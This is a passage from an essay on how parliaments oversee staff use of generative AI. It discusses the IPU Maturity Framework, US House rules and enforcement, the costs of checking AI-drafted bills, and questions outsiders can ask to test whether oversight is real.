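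They apply only to tools the Senate controls. In September, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, said his office used an AI staffer called Albert for research. His office did not answer NPR's questions about which system Albert runs on and whether it complies with Senate rules.

In October the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they wanted to know about document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity. These are sensible questions, and an outsider could ask the House the same ones about its own AI. The House has to adopt its rules again when a new Congress starts in January 2027, which gives its leaders an opportunity to settle the answers.

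### The IPU's guideline and its Maturity Framework

The IPU's guideline on human oversight recommends that a parliament's AI policy name a post or body with the authority to withdraw a system that does not meet set standards. It also advises parliaments to write measurable criteria for acceptable behaviour, train managers as well as technical staff to assess systems, and produce regular oversight reports and review them promptly. For generative AI, it also recommends a digital channel for user feedback and more frequent human checks.

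The power to withdraw a system would have helped little in the Luna case. Claude had not malfunctioned, and removing it from every office because one aide made a pasting mistake would have been disproportionate. Removal would also not have affected the aide with the personal Claude account. Quarterly reports would have been more useful, because a list of unused licences, offices without a policy and breaches found would have given the House's leaders much of the information they instead got from the Post.

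In November 2025 the IPU (2025) announced a framework with which parliaments can assess themselves. Williamson (2025), in *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*, describes six levels:

| Level | Use of AI | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Ad hoc | A few people use AI informally | None |
| 1: Initial | The parliament assesses its needs and starts basic training | A basic structure and first policies |
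| 2: Emerging | Pilot projects | A full ethics policy and systematic risk management |
| 3: Implementation | Systematic use | Enforcement and public reporting |
| 4: Integration | AI is part of most functions | Monitoring in real time and regular audits |
| 5: Leadership | Early adoption of new technology | Rules that anticipate it, and a role in setting global standards |

Parliaments assess their governance, technical capability, organisation and democratic impact separately, and can be at different levels in each. On the evidence in the Post, the House would probably be at about Level 3 for technical capability, because it supplies tools on a large scale, but lower for governance, because it does not appear to publish regular reports or enforce its rules. An assessor who read only the list of penalties could easily miss the difference between the two levels. In explaining the framework,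 the IPU warns that governance without organisational capability "remains theoretical", and this is largely true of the House's penalties.

The Spanish Senate used the framework and also found that its governance lagged behind its relatively strong technical capability. Its guidelines had not covered risk management or measurable indicators. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the Senate is now setting up a public inventory of its systems, indicators of AI use and channels for reporting incidents. In a poll at the same webinar, roughly a third of respondents placed their parliament at each of Levels 0, 1 and 2, so nearly all of those parliaments had yet to reach Level 3, where the framework expects enforcement.

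The framework's main weakness as a guide to enforcement is that it introduces checks too late. A parliament at Level 0 may already have aides who send AI-written amendments to its lawyers, and it should not wait until it has advanced three levels to check them. Williamson presents the levels as a planning aid, not a fixed sequence, so leaders can start with enforcement. They should also add the number of errors that reviewers catch or miss to the sample metrics, which already include the number of AI applications and staff literacy scores.

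### Questions for a secretary general

Sarah Davies, Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, presented her paper to secretaries general in Istanbul in April 2026. She asked them who in their parliament is talking to whom about AI, and whether only the digital staff are involved. She also asked whether their parliament has guidance on generative AI and, if so, whether it has shared it widely. The US House had guidance, but the Post's interviews suggest that it had not shared it widely. Of all these instruments, her question about guidance would have found the problem with the least effort, because a secretary general can test the answer by asking ten people who work in the parliament.

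Davies also proposes that digital staff, users and a manager answer eight questions together before a project begins. The questions cover what the problem is, how much time staff can spare, who leads, how long the work will take, when the team can change course, what the project will cost, where people may disagree, and whether the parliament needs AI or could change the process instead.

The Commons office that handles written questions learned why the last point matters. It was receiving up to 500 questions a day, up from about 300. Developers spent several months working on an automatic editing tool and a search for duplicate questions. The search saved some time, although accounts of how much differ. The editing tool made less progress, and in the end the office simply reduced the number of editing rules.

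The eight questions are about running a project, so asking them would not have caught a careless summary. A parliament could add a ninth question about how many errors it will accept, who will count them, and who can switch the tool off. It also needs to make sure that the person who can switch a tool off is told about every tool in use. Davies warns that AI projects in the UK Parliament may come through four routes, one of which is staff building their own tools.

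### What leaders have to pay for

Leaders see the price of an AI licence on an invoice, but they usually don't see the staff time needed to check the outputs. Suppose 200 people in a parliament use AI for work that others rely on, and each needs an hour a week for checking. Over 44 weeks that comes to 8,800 hours, or five and a half full-time posts at 1,600 hours each. If leaders do not provide this time, staff will take it from other work or skip the checks.

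AI can also save time in one office while adding work in another. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* says that, according to Politico's sources, lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than writing them from scratch would take. Some drafts cite earlier statutes incorrectly. Others define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a programme. According to Antena 3's *Angajaţii din Congresul american scriu legi cu Claude şi ChatGPT*, Politico spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked for or with the office. Their estimates are informed, but nobody has published timings.

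The office was also receiving 72 per cent more requests in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying*. Each was the first year of a new Congress, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how much of the rise came from AI.

As a hypothetical example, if each request takes the office ten hours, an increase from 100 requests to 172 raises its workload from 1,000 hours to 1,720. If a quarter of the 172 arrive as AI drafts that each need three extra hours of repair, that adds only 129 hours. A ban on AI drafts would therefore give little relief unless it also reduced the number of requests, and the House would still need more drafters. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) likewise describes the AI drafts as part of a much longer decline.

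The drafters could also ask offices for a one-page description of what a bill should do, rather than a finished text. Wade Ballou, who led the drafters' office until 2024, told Politico that AI can't determine whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. An aide who writes that page has to ask her member which one to use. Politico also reported that aides who draft with AI know their own bills less well, and writing the description would help with that too.

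Secure tools need staff time as well as money. While testing the full version of Copilot, the UK Parliament found that Copilot's use of document-sharing links might give people access to confidential material. For example, someone may have shared a draft report through a link that works for hundreds of colleagues, who are unlikely to find it by chance but could find it through an AI search. The parliament paused the full rollout to check old permissions, and aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027. AI agents can also add a charge for every query. One agent meant to sort an MP's email never went live because it was too expensive and complex, and staff are rebuilding it with a simpler tool at a fraction of the monthly cost.

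Leaders also have to make it safe to report errors. In the House, an aide who realises he has pasted a constituent's address into a chatbot risks his job by saying so, and will probably say nothing. A parliament could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within a day, and keep penalties for people who conceal a mistake or knowingly break a rule. The report needs only four lines: what the AI produced, what was wrong, how someone noticed and where the text had already gone. Somebody then has to read these reports each week and warn other offices that use the same tool.

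When the promise takes effect, reported errors will probably rise. Leaders should not treat this as a failure, because three reports a year from 500 users are more likely to mean that errors are going unreported than that few occur.

### Keeping pace with the executive

Some people think rules like these would slow legislatures down when they need to keep pace with the executive. The Trump administration has promoted AI throughout the government, and people familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress adopted it quickly to keep up. One of them argued that Congress cannot oversee the executive effectively if it works more slowly. A department that writes with AI can send a committee far more paper than its members can read. Lotriet says stacks of reports already reach South African members only a day or two before a meeting, and she expects AI to help them ask better questions.

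Delay also causes problems inside the institution. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes Zach Florman, a House communications director who built his own bot to track the day's business on the floor. The bot seems useful, but when staff have to build their own tools, the administration may not know that those tools exist.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that security is often a pretext for delay, since large companies use the same tools with sensitive data. His group has an interest in wider adoption, but Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a nonpartisan think tank, partly agrees. He considers the risk of leaks significant but does not think it best explains the slow approvals. The sergeant at arms takes the blame if a tool goes wrong, and so has a reason to withhold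 approval.

Faster analysis does little to help legislators scrutinise the executive if the results are unreliable. Suppose a committee has an LLM compare a department's budget with last year's, the LLM misreads the figures, and the chair accuses the minister of hiding a cut that doesn't exist. The minister can easily correct her, and people will be less likely to believe the committee when it finds a real cut. If the rules are weakly enforced, aides can also expose the committee's plans by pasting them into private accounts. Legislators are also in a weaker position to demand the executive's AI records if they cannot produce their own.

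Neither side has measured whether AI has improved or weakened scrutiny in Congress. The unused licences suggest that access to a chatbot is not the main obstacle in the House, although senators who want agents do face a restriction. It is probably best to adopt some uses sooner than others. A committee can start using AI now to search a department's published reports, with a page number for every claim, because staff can check the answers quickly and the reports are already public. It has much more reason to wait before letting an agent read its email.

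Leaders can also correct the incentive that Schuman describes. He says the sergeant at arms would probably respond if the leaders' senior staff asked for a faster review. If the leaders also sign the approval themselves and set a date to review it, the official no longer carries all the risk of the decision.

### How an outsider can recognise real oversight

A journalist, auditor or citizen can usually obtain a policy or a summary of it, but a policy is weak evidence of what people do. These requests are more revealing:

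| Ask for | An answer that suggests a policy on paper | An answer that suggests real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | A summary on a website | The full text, which staff chosen at random can explain |
| The tools | A list of approved products | A public inventory with the person who can withdraw each tool and the date of its last review |
| The checks | "Staff are responsible for reviewing outputs" | How many documents someone checked, and which errors they found |
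| The time | An instruction to verify everything | Hours for checking in the budget and in committee timetables |
| The consequences | A list of penalties | Anonymous examples of retraining, withdrawn access or a suspended tool |
| Members' offices | A claim that the policy covers the whole parliament | The number of offices with a policy, and an admission of which ones the rules do not reach |

The UK Parliament's pause of Copilot is a good example of a consequence because it delayed a project Parliament wanted. The problem surfaced late, and finding it earlier would have been better still.

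A report of no breaches means little unless it states how many documents were checked, because inspectors who checked none would also have no breaches to report. Even if they examined 60 random documents and found no breaches, as many as 5 per cent of all documents could still break the rules.

An outsider can learn more by following one known error. For the defence-bill summary, she could ask who noticed the error, how long it had been public, whether the record shows the correction, and what the office now does differently. The public answer to the last question is that Luna told her staff to double-check and be more thorough. The office could give a stronger answer by naming the person who now reads each summary before filing.
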